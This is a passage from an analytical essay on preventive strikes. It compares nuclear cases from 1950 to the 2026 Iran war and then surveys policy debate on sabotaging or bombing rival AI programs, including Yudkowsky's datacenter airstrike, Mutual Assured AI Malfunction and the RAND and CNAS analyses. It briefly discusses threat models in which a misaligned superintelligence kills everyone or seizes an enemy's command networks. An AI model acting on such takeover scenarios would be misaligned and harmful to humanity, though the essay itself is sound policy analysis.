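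Secret sabotage raises a similar difficulty. A leader today can use malicious software or targeted sanctions without asking for a bombing plan. Volpe suggests that this makes considering force more complicated than it was under Kennedy. A government that chose a computer worm over an air raid could look restrained in a record of military strikes.

The data on why states attack end in 2000, so later cases can test the findings independently. Israel's 2007 strike on Syria clearly fits them. Syria was an autocracy, had fought several wars with Israel, and had interests sharply opposed to Israel's.

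Iran is a harder test, because Fuhrmann and Kreps made a forecast about it in January 2012. They judged an attack less likely than the news coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an overt war with Iran, but they did not rule one out. No such raid took place for thirteen years. In 2024 Iran and Israel attacked each other's territory directly, so they had a violent history by the time Israel struck in June 2025. The United States, which also struck that month, had fought Iran at sea in 1988. Its raid fits the pattern only if researchers count that clash as a violent history.

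Their forecast of the results was partly right. They warned that Iran's plants were dispersed and that there might be some nobody knew about, and both have been problems since 2025. They also expected Iran to rebuild whatever it lost relatively quickly, but it has not visibly done so at the three main sites.

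## What the cases show about prosperous states

The statistical studies focus mainly on what makes a target threatening, but the attacker's wealth could also matter. Wealth does not remove the motive for preventive attack, although a rich country has cities, factories and markets to lose and so should be reluctant to start a war it could avoid. The United States left its rivals' nuclear programs alone in 1950 and 1964, but it bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, when it was far richer. Israel bombed reactors in 1981 and 2007.

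### Six decisions compared

Several of the incomes below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and his successors, who estimated output per head across countries and centuries. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that the series adjusts for inflation and differences in living costs. The price base varies by row, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Decision | Attacker's income per head | Attacker's growth | Target's income per head | Trade between the two | Outcome |
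| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1950 | $9,561 | 8.7% | $2,841 | Under 1% of American trade | No attack |
| United States on China, 1964 | $18,057 (in 1960) | 5.8% | $1,057 (in 1960) | Almost none, because of an American embargo | No attack |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | $8,617 | About 4% per head | Roughly $2,200 | None | Struck |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | About $25,000 | About 6% | About $2,000 | Almost none | Struck |
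| United States on Iran, 2025 | $55,335 (in 2018) | About 2% | $17,011 (in 2018) | Under 0.01% of American trade | Struck |
| United States on Iran, 2026 | As in 2025 | About 2% the year before | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | Struck, opening a war |

The 1950 row is in 1990 prices, and the rows for China and Iran are in 2011 prices. The 2007 row uses market exchange rates, which make a poor country look poorer than it is. Our World in Data notes that newer research has substantially raised the estimates of Chinese output in the 1950s, but on these figures the average American in 1960 was still about seventeen times richer than the average Chinese person.

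In every case, the attacker was at least three times as rich as its target. Its economy was also growing, although the United States had just emerged from a recession when officials rejected war in April 1950. China's 1964 nuclear test came during an American boom. In that year's prices, US GDP per head reached $3,565, up from $3,366 in 1963, according to *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

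Israel in 1981 is a weak example of prosperity. Its income per head, by the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) estimate, was close to Spain's and about three-fifths of the American level. Prices in Israel were more than doubling every year, and the government relied on American aid. Iraq was in worse trouble. A separate FRED series shows its income per head falling by about a fifth between 1980 and 1981, as the war with Iran cut into its oil exports. (The table converts that series from 2005 prices, so the Iraqi figure is only approximate.)

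Even without the 1981 raid, the cases don't support the claim that wealth prevents attacks. The United States struck Iran in 2025, when its people were richer than they had been in 1950, when it chose not to strike the Soviet Union. We can't conclude that wealth made it more aggressive either, because the targets also differed. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in 1950, and Iran had no comparable ability in 2025.

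Wealth could affect a state's decision to strike by giving it more to lose and paying for the means to attack, but it may not reduce the fear that makes a strike attractive.

### More to lose

The papers of 1950 and 1964 do not give damage to the American economy as a reason for restraint, but economic arguments appear later. During the North Korean crisis of 1994, General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, estimated that a war there would cost the countries involved and their neighbors more than $1 trillion in destroyed property and lost business. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reported the estimate in his history *The Two Koreas*. Luck also thought as many as a million people might die, which was probably a stronger objection than the economic losses.

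In December 2011, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta argued publicly against bombing Iran. He said a strike would delay the program by a year or two at best, strengthen Iran's government at home and expose American forces to retaliation. He warned of "severe economic consequences" for Europe and the United States only after making these points. He called both economies, still weak after a financial crisis, fragile. His economic argument would have had less force in a boom, because a thriving economy can absorb a shock more easily, even though it has more to lose in total.

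Officials have therefore given economic loss as a reason for restraint, though a secondary one. The risk of such loss did not stop President Trump from bombing Iran in June 2025. The day after the strikes, he demanded that everyone keep oil prices down, which suggests that he had the cost in mind and expected others to help contain it.

How much a rich state risks depends heavily on whether it expects a raid or a war. The attacks of 1981 and 2007 did no visible damage to Israel's economy because neither Iraq nor Syria hit back. Even the twelve days of fighting in June 2025 had only a brief effect. Output shrank at an annual rate of 3.5 percent that quarter, a loss of slightly under 1 percent, and grew at an annual rate of 12.4 percent in the next, according to first estimates from Israel's statistics office. An official who expected another short exchange in 2026 would have had little economic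 reason to oppose it.

### Paying for the means

The effect of wealth on military means is much easier to see. Israel was a rich country by June 2025 and still needed American bombers to reach the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

A state's ability to carry out a preventive strike depends more on the size of its economy than on its income per head. Luxembourg had a higher income per head than the United States in 1981 but no combat aircraft. A state can also get its weapons from a rich ally. Israel bombed Osirak with American-built F-16s, so the raid depended at least as much on American industry as on Israeli wealth.

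Prosperous states can also afford alternatives to attack, though their leaders may not choose them. After the decision of 1950, the United States rearmed, raising military spending to about 14 percent of national output by 1953, more than double the share three years earlier. It could also have afforded to keep deterring Iran, a much weaker country, for decades, but it chose to strike.

Poorer states have also considered preventive strikes when they had the aircraft. India was one of the world's poorest countries when Indira Gandhi considered bombing Pakistan's plant at Kahuta in 1984. The IMF puts India's income per head that year at $731, against $1,316 in Pakistan. The Soviet Union, with an income per head well under half the American level, seriously considered striking China in 1969. Both governments held back, so restraint is not limited to rich countries. India's officials cited war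 and international condemnation, reasons that closely resemble the American ones.

### Fear for survival

Prime Minister Begin argued in 1981 that an Iraqi bomb might destroy Israel, a fear that a higher standard of living would not have eased. By 2007 Israel had ended its runaway inflation and become considerably richer, yet Prime Minister Olmert also decided that he could not accept a hostile neighbor's reactor. Two decisions by one country are weak evidence, but if prosperity had removed the motive for such strikes, we would expect some sign of it in the second decision.

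Wealth may even make a state more afraid of a rival's weapons. If George Rathjens was right about how much the United States would suffer from losing a few large cities, a rich country has good reason to fear even a small arsenal. That fear can be a reason to strike before the rival has a bomb and to hold back once it has one.

Fear for survival explains the American strikes on Iran less well. Iran had no missile that could reach the American mainland, and American intelligence did not think it was building a bomb. Schub's explanation for unequal rivals probably fits better: when a strong state expects to win with little loss, even a moderate danger can seem worth removing. Wealth contributed to that expectation by paying for the bombers. In this case, the military advantage that wealth brought may have outweighed the caution it encouraged.

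### What the 2026 war cost

The war that began on February 28, 2026, was much more expensive than the earlier raids. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most of the Gulf's oil and gas, and by attacking neighbors allied with the United States. In the war's second week, Chatham House's *How will the Iran war affect the global economy?* (2026) judged that even a long war would do limited harm to world output, though some emerging economies were vulnerable to high energy prices.

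The Gulf economies fared differently. In April the IMF cut its forecast for growth across the Middle East and North Africa in 2026 to 1.1 percent, from 3.2 percent the year before. It expected output to fall by 8.6 percent in Qatar, whose main gas plant had suffered heavy damage, by 6.8 percent in Iraq and by 6.1 percent in Iran, according to Gulf Times' *IMF cuts Mena 2026 growth forecast to 1.1% over Iran war* (2026). In January it had expected Iran to grow by about 1 percent. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that five of the Gulf's eight oil and gas producers were expected to shrink, while Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman would grow more slowly.

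Estimates of the physical damage vary with what they include. The Stimson Center cites $58 billion for repairing more than 80 energy facilities in the Arab Gulf states. In November the insurer Allianz Trade put all physical damage across the region at just over $200 billion and projected that the total cost to Gulf economies would reach $790 billion by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *US-Iran war has caused over $200 billion in damage in the Gulf* (2026). The $200 billion may include the $58 billion, so adding them could count the same damage twice.

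The attackers fared differently. Vision of Humanity's *The hidden price of the Iran war*, which reports work by the Institute for Economics and Peace, lists Israel, Iran and the Gulf states among the countries facing the largest losses relative to the size of their economies. In one of its scenarios, Iran loses around 15 percent of its output. The institute expected worldwide losses of about $3.5 trillion if the war resumed after a pause, which is about $2.2 trillion more than in the milder scenario. The fighting escalated again in July.

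The United States paid for its military operations and was affected by higher oil prices, but none of the damage in the Gulf estimates was on American soil. Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded at around $84 a barrel on August 10, below the $120 to $150 that many people had feared early in the war, according to The National's *Why the Gulf's economy has defied early war predictions* (2026). By then the Gulf's main problem was whether it could produce, ship and sell its oil and gas at all.

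Many of the losses therefore fell on prosperous states that had not started the war, including the Gulf states. This weakens the argument that wealth restrains attackers, because a government mainly weighs its own country's losses.

In January 2026 a senior Saudi official told the news agency AFP that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman had persuaded Trump to give Iran a chance because they feared "grave blowbacks in the region." If so, fear of the consequences may have delayed the war by about six weeks. But the official had an interest in claiming credit, and the United States may have wanted the time to move forces into place or to negotiate. The feared blowback also included missiles, so the motive would be only partly economic.

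The evidence that economic losses shortened the war is no stronger. The ceasefire in April and the memorandum in June both came while the Gulf's exports were badly disrupted, as we would expect if the losses were pushing both sides to settle. But neither agreement held. In July the IMF still assumed that the strait would start to reopen in the middle of the month, and in August Iran and Oman were still negotiating over it.

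Losses may have led to pauses in the fighting but not to peace. Stopping would also not recover past losses, so only future losses give a government a reason to stop. Moderate oil prices kept those tolerable for Washington.

### Development, trade and peace

In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests are all associated with fewer wars and armed disputes in general. He argued that they also explain the peace among democracies, which other scholars had credited to elections.

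Development might have this effect partly because conquest is less profitable than it used to be. An army could seize wealth when it came mostly from land, but an invader is likely to destroy the skills, finance and voluntary cooperation that a modern economy depends on. Gartzke recognized that development could also make conflict more likely, because it lets a state fight far from home. He expected rich neighbors to fight each other less, but rich countries to be more able to use force over distant policy disputes.

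A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from having a weapon, not to take its land. Israel did not want Iraqi land in 1981, and the United States did not want the tunnels at Isfahan, so the falling value of conquest gave neither a reason to hold back. The attackers' interests were also sharply opposed to those of their targets, and there was little commerce between them. Gartzke's findings therefore give no strong reason to expect peace in these cases, despite the attackers' wealth. His data also cover armed disputes of every kind, few of which involve nuclear plants.

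Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) deals more directly with fear of the future, arguing that leaders' expectations of future trade matter more than its present volume. A state that expects profitable trade to continue has a good reason to keep the peace. If it depends on a rival and expects to lose access to markets or raw materials, it may fight before the loss weakens it. Japan in 1941 is the best-known example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked in December.

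In the earlier numerical example, attacking was worth 0.50 to the declining state and waiting was worth 0.46, so it attacked. Suppose peaceful trade with the rival is worth another 0.05 a year and war would end that trade for good.

- If the state expects the trade to continue, waiting is worth 0.46 + 0.05 = 0.51, so it waits.
- If it expects the rival to cut off trade after the first year, only that year's trade counts. Waiting is worth 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.465, so it attacks.

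Both cases have the same volume of trade today and differ only in the forecast. The first result also assumes that the rival will not use the trade as leverage once it is strong. If the rival can threaten a war that would end the trade, it can demand concessions worth up to the full 0.05 a year, and much of the benefit of waiting disappears.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that if trade makes war more expensive for one state, its enemy may become more willing to escalate because it expects that state to give way. Trade could therefore raise or lower the overall chance of war. They also object that studies such as Copeland's do not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system, which makes the theory hard to apply in advance.

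Copeland tested his argument on 40 periods of crisis and war among major powers between 1790 and 1991, and reported support for it in 86.7 percent of them. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that the sample contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, so it leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep that peace, Copeland's method would miss it. Fordham also points out that Copeland's book covers some periods in only a few sentences and never defines a great power.

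Fordham's objection about the sample is persuasive, and it makes the 86.7 percent figure a poor guide to how often expectations about trade lead to war. He still considers the central idea sensible, and thinks it improves on the usual argument that trade raises the cost of fighting, because the cost of losing a trading partner was always the value of future trade.

The nuclear cases cannot settle this debate because the attackers and their targets hardly traded. The United States had restricted exports to the Soviet Union since 1948, and had banned trade with China since the Korean War and most trade with Iran since 1995. Israel and its Arab targets were formally at war. In 2007, almost the only goods moving openly from Israeli-held territory to Syria were apples that the Red Cross helped transport from the occupied Golan Heights.

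Hostility had also helped to end or prevent this trade long before anyone planned an attack. Even if strikes are more common between countries that don't trade, the same enmity may explain both the strike and the lack of trade. To test whether trade restrains a preventive attacker, we would need a case in which a rich state feared a major trading partner's nuclear program and had the means to destroy it. None of these six decisions is such a case, so they offer little guidance about rivals whose economies depend on each other, as those of the United States and China do.

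In the 2026 war, however, the United States felt the effects of attacking Iran despite buying almost nothing from it, because Iran could disrupt other countries' exports. A war between two rivals can therefore harm them more than their direct trade suggests.

### Wealth and military power together

The six decisions involve only two attackers, both democracies with powerful air forces. Poor states are missing from the cases partly because they seldom have the means to strike. Rich states are usually stronger than the countries whose programs they fear. If rich states attack more often, the cause could be their weapons, their weak opponents or the number of programs they try to prevent.

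Separating the effect of wealth from that of military strength would require cases of states that had one without the other. The closest examples of poor states with strong militaries are India in 1984 and the Soviet Union in 1969, but both had reason to fear retaliation, so poverty probably does not explain their restraint. A rich state without the means to strike could feel just as threatened and leave no record of considering an attack, because no official would bother to propose one.

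## Expert arguments about strikes on AI programs

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI program to keep it from building AGI, so experts considering the possibility have to reason from theory, the nuclear cases and forecasts about the technology. Many worry less about AGI than about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain.

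### Yudkowsky's airstrike

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI models. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and limit how much compute anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He thought nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

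Yudkowsky's proposed ban differs from the raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran because it would bind the countries that enforced it, including their armed forces. The attackers in those raids had nuclear weapons and meant to keep them. He expected a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever built it, so a friendly government's data center would be as dangerous as a hostile one's.

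If the danger is extinction, even a raid that might start a nuclear war can look justified. Suppose, as an invented example, that a raid carries a 10 percent risk of a war that would kill half of humanity. The expected loss is 5 percent of everyone alive, so the raid has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. It could fail that test even if superintelligence were certain to be fatal, because the data center might never have produced one, or another country might have produced one soon afterwards. (Counting future generations would favor the raid, provided humanity recovered from the war.)

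The case for the airstrike therefore depends on whether the wider halt would hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, mainly because of the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Robert Johnson objected in 1964 that delaying China's bomb would be worthwhile only if something fundamental changed in the meantime. Supporters of a halt can answer that researchers would use the time to learn how to control superintelligence, though nobody knows how long that would take.

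The legal basis for the airstrike is weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members no right to bomb a country that breaks it. The case is weaker still against a country that never joined Yudkowsky's proposed agreement, because that country would not have broken any commitment.

### Mutual sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that great powers would restrain each other by threatening sabotage, even without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centers.

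The argument has four premises:

- A state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
- It could detect the bid in time.
- It could sabotage the program.
- Knowing this, the rival would not make the bid.

Each premise has critics, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several of them. It compares MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts." The attacks on Iran were preventive rather than pre-emptive, since Iran had no bomb to use. The comparison is apt because the attackers aimed to disable a program, not to retaliate. It is also discouraging, because years of sabotage and threats did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and its enemies went to war with it again five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote.

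### Would a state fear for its survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps to find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The state could promise to use the technology peacefully, but the commitment problem applies here too, and they doubt that Russia, for example, would believe such a promise from the United States. They add that even allies would worry that the state might lose control of what it built.

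Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination as the first of MAIM's main claims. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could quickly become a large one through "intelligence recursion," their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems.

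Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of recursive self-improvement are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. This makes recursive self-improvement more plausible, but it does not show how fast the process would go without people, or whether shortages of chips and electricity would slow it down.

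James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining theory of war, argues in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed the other side's whole arsenal or a perfect defense against whatever survived. No state could test either realistically beforehand. The other side could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread propaganda that weakens societies from within.

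Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive. Few governments would accept the loss of two cities. But the chances might not be independent, because a superintelligence that took over the enemy's command network could disable every weapon at once. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the more worried view.

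Fearon also questions how anyone can usefully define something that is assumed to be beyond what people can now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They say that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The point is fair, but it makes claims about such a threat nearly impossible to test, and a government could use it to justify almost any attack.

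Even if Fearon is wrong about AGI's eventual effects, a state that attacked a rival's AGI program before it succeeded would still face a rival with working nuclear weapons. An early strike would therefore be no safer, even though the worst fears about superintelligence make it more attractive.

Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Leaders could also fail to recognize a real threat. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of MIRI doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures in time. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

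Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks. This is a good reason to expect agencies to have plans, but it is weak evidence that a president would use one. In 1963 the American military had a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants, but no president ordered the attack.

### Could it see the bid coming?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress toward superintelligence is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI systems the way they can count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI systems' abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments with the same information could easily disagree about which was ahead.

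Abecassis argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are wrong, they write, states could agree to act at an earlier stage and use inspections to check that nobody had passed it. This is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of cooperation that MAIM was initially supposed not to need.

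Other critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line and concede that "AGI" would be too vague. They also argue that deterrence does not always need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

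The analogy is weak because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas automated research happens inside a company's computers. It also differs from today's AI-assisted research only by degree, so a rival's spies could observe the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, warn that a state might therefore attack too early on the basis of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They are partly right, since Debs and Monteiro's model predicts attacks based on weak evidence with or without a named policy. But MAIM recommends early, limited sabotage to signal discomfort. A state attacked this way before it had crossed any line would learn that restraint did not protect it.

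### Kreps on ambiguity

Sarah Kreps, who with Matthew Fuhrmann compiled much of the data on strikes on nuclear programs, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. In her chapter of a joint publication with colleagues, she compares it to the years between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that governments will again have trouble judging what their rivals can do and what would provoke them, and that the longer this lasts, the more chances they will have to miscalculate.

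She therefore argues that faster progress could be safer if rivals can follow it. Even if companies kept their code private, rivals could learn a good deal from test results, compute use and what the companies disclose about their models. Auditors could inspect chips, and energy use would show roughly how much training was going on. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and learn how the other side might interpret a blockade or sanctions. Two rivals that expected the same consequences from a move would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

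Kreps acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not. She also concedes that an AI system's errors could mislead leaders who trusted it too much. Miles Brundage, in another chapter, sees the speed as the problem, because competing companies are already cutting safety tests short and neglecting security. He forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's forecast is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one deliberately speeds up development.

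More fundamentally, better information addresses only one of the two causes of war in Fearon's theory. Kreps's transparency would prevent some wars that begin because governments misjudge each other, but it would not solve the commitment problem. A state that could see exactly when its rival would overtake it would also know how long it had left to attack, which could make a deliberate war easier to plan.

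### Could it sabotage the program?

Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case that states have the means to disrupt a rival's AI program. The most advanced AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. They describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax" and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather use to stay ahead.

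Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a program. Missiles might, but they are also more likely to provoke retaliation. The leading AI powers are both nuclear-armed, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity."

Delaying an AI program might matter more than delaying a nuclear program did. If two rivals are only months apart, an attack that sets the leader back six months could put the other side ahead. But that side would then become the obvious target for the next attack, so neither could expect a lasting advantage from sabotage alone.

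Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of losing the project can deter a state even if it doesn't know who is responsible. But the state must at least know that it is being sabotaged. Stuxnet hid its effects from the operators at Natanz, so it gave Iran no reason to stop enriching.

### Would the threat deter?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make what seems to be the most important objection. They argue that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well take the chance. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to deter it.

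Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and has to spend 20 to attempt it. If sabotage stopped the program, the state would lose the 20.

| Chance that sabotage works | Extra penalty if it does | Expected value of racing | Expected value of stopping | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | None | 30 − 20 = 10 | 0 | Race |
| 90% | None | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 | Stop |
| 70% | 20 | 30 − 20 − 14 = −4 | 0 | Stop |
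| 90% | None | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20, from fear that the rival will build it | Race |

Without an extra penalty, sabotage has to be more than 80 percent reliable to deter this state. In the last row, the state believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will win, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. For simplicity, the example assumes that racing removes that chance. The state then races even though sabotage is almost certain. A threat therefore works best when the state making it can show that it is also holding back.

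Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Repeated sabotage and warnings might push the state toward less risky research methods. Protecting its data centers would use up resources, and the decision to protect them would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This may all be true, but it describes a contest of sabotage and defense, as with Iran, rather than deterrence. However, they maintain that in practice no state would risk everything to pursue superintelligence if it expected such a response.

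The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and could count as an act of war. Current international law gives their argument very little support, though they expect norms to change as officials understand the danger. The American government attacked Iran without waiting for such a change, so the law might not stop a strike. But a government that relied on Hendrycks and Khoja's interpretation would have few allies on the legal question.

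In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that rivals instead rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets them first. Their strategy requires no agreement with China and threatens nobody's program, so it avoids many of MAIM's difficulties. But it would be of little use against the kind of rogue superintelligence Yudkowsky fears.

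### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Most of the debate over MAIM is about how to stop a rival's AI program. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller instead asks how a country can keep others from attacking its own program. He sorts the methods into three groups, each of which changes a different part of Fearon's calculation.

| Method | Examples | Effect on a potential attacker |
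| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect | Strengthen or hide facilities, and prepare to recover from an attack | Lowers the chance that an attack will work |
| Threaten | Promise retaliation | Raises the cost of attacking now |
| Reassure | Be open about the program, or share the technology | Makes waiting more attractive |

The threat of retaliation is most credible against a missile strike, which is unmistakable. It is less credible against a cyberattack or an assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish and may hesitate to go to war over limited damage. A country therefore most needs protection against covert attacks.

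The methods can also work against each other. A government that hides its data centers cannot easily reassure anyone about what is in them, and its rivals may attack before construction is finished. MAIM's supporters therefore advise states not to protect their AI programs in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mueller gives more weight to the risk that rivals will attack a program because it is vulnerable. Iran faced both dangers. Its enemies bombed the plants they could reach, and its tunneling gave them a new reason to attack.

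### A monopoly to defend

Burdette and Demelash of RAND give the most systematic application of preventive-war theory to AGI. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research that quotes their paper, four variables determine the danger:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

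The first three correspond closely to the bargaining models. The fourth also appears in the case of Germany in 1914. Burdette and Demelash include the possibility that the rival would make excessive demands without fighting. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears this kind of peace.

They then worked through three scenarios and found the probability of war low in absolute terms. They judged war more likely if a state with AGI was trying to keep its monopoly than if a state was trying to prevent a rival from gaining one.

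There are good reasons to expect this. A state with AGI would know that the technology worked and what it could do, while a state without it might still be unsure whether to believe the forecasts. AGI might also improve the attacker's cyberweapons and defenses, making an attack more effective and less harmful to the attacker. This also fits Schub's finding that war is most likely between a strong state and a weak but rising one.

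The nuclear record also gives some support. The United States and Israel, which carried out the strikes that were not part of an ongoing war, both had nuclear weapons, and their targets did not. Israel was protecting a regional monopoly in 1981 and 2007. Egypt considered attacking Dimona in 1967 to prevent that monopoly, but held back. But the United States, short of both bombs and intelligence, did not use its worldwide monopoly to stop the Soviet program. A state that had only just built AGI might similarly have a monopoly it could not yet turn into military power.

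The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the finding but changes some of the wording. Its abstract describes scenarios in which preventive pressure leads to "preventive military action" rather than "preventive wars," and it compares the likelihood of "preventive attacks" rather than of war. The new terms are more accurate because they include limited attacks that do not lead to war, as in Syria in 2007. They also narrow the finding's reassurance, because both abstracts describe the probability of war as low, but neither makes that claim about cyberattacks or sabotage.

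In the revised paper, Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Import AI argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become might make leaders more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, because they might then form an opinion during a crisis or, as Kennedy did about the Chinese bomb, before anyone had studied the question.

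Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen, but they are less reassured. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might do so again if its rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. They add that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis over the island more dangerous. A war there might destroy much of the AI industry even if neither side set out to attack it.

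### Stokes's report and its headlines

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would change the competition between the United States and China. He doubts that either country would become dominant just by building AGI. The country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable.

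He makes nine recommendations, none of which is a strike. One is that officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington would step in to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI.

The options he discusses range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site in Canada. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes his warning that a strike would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event on September 3, he went further than his formal recommendation and said the Pentagon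 and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

The press described all this in stronger terms. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is defensible as an account of the event but not of the recommendation. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presented the exercise as a proposal to attack. Stokes held no government office, so even a real proposal would not mean that a government had considered a strike.

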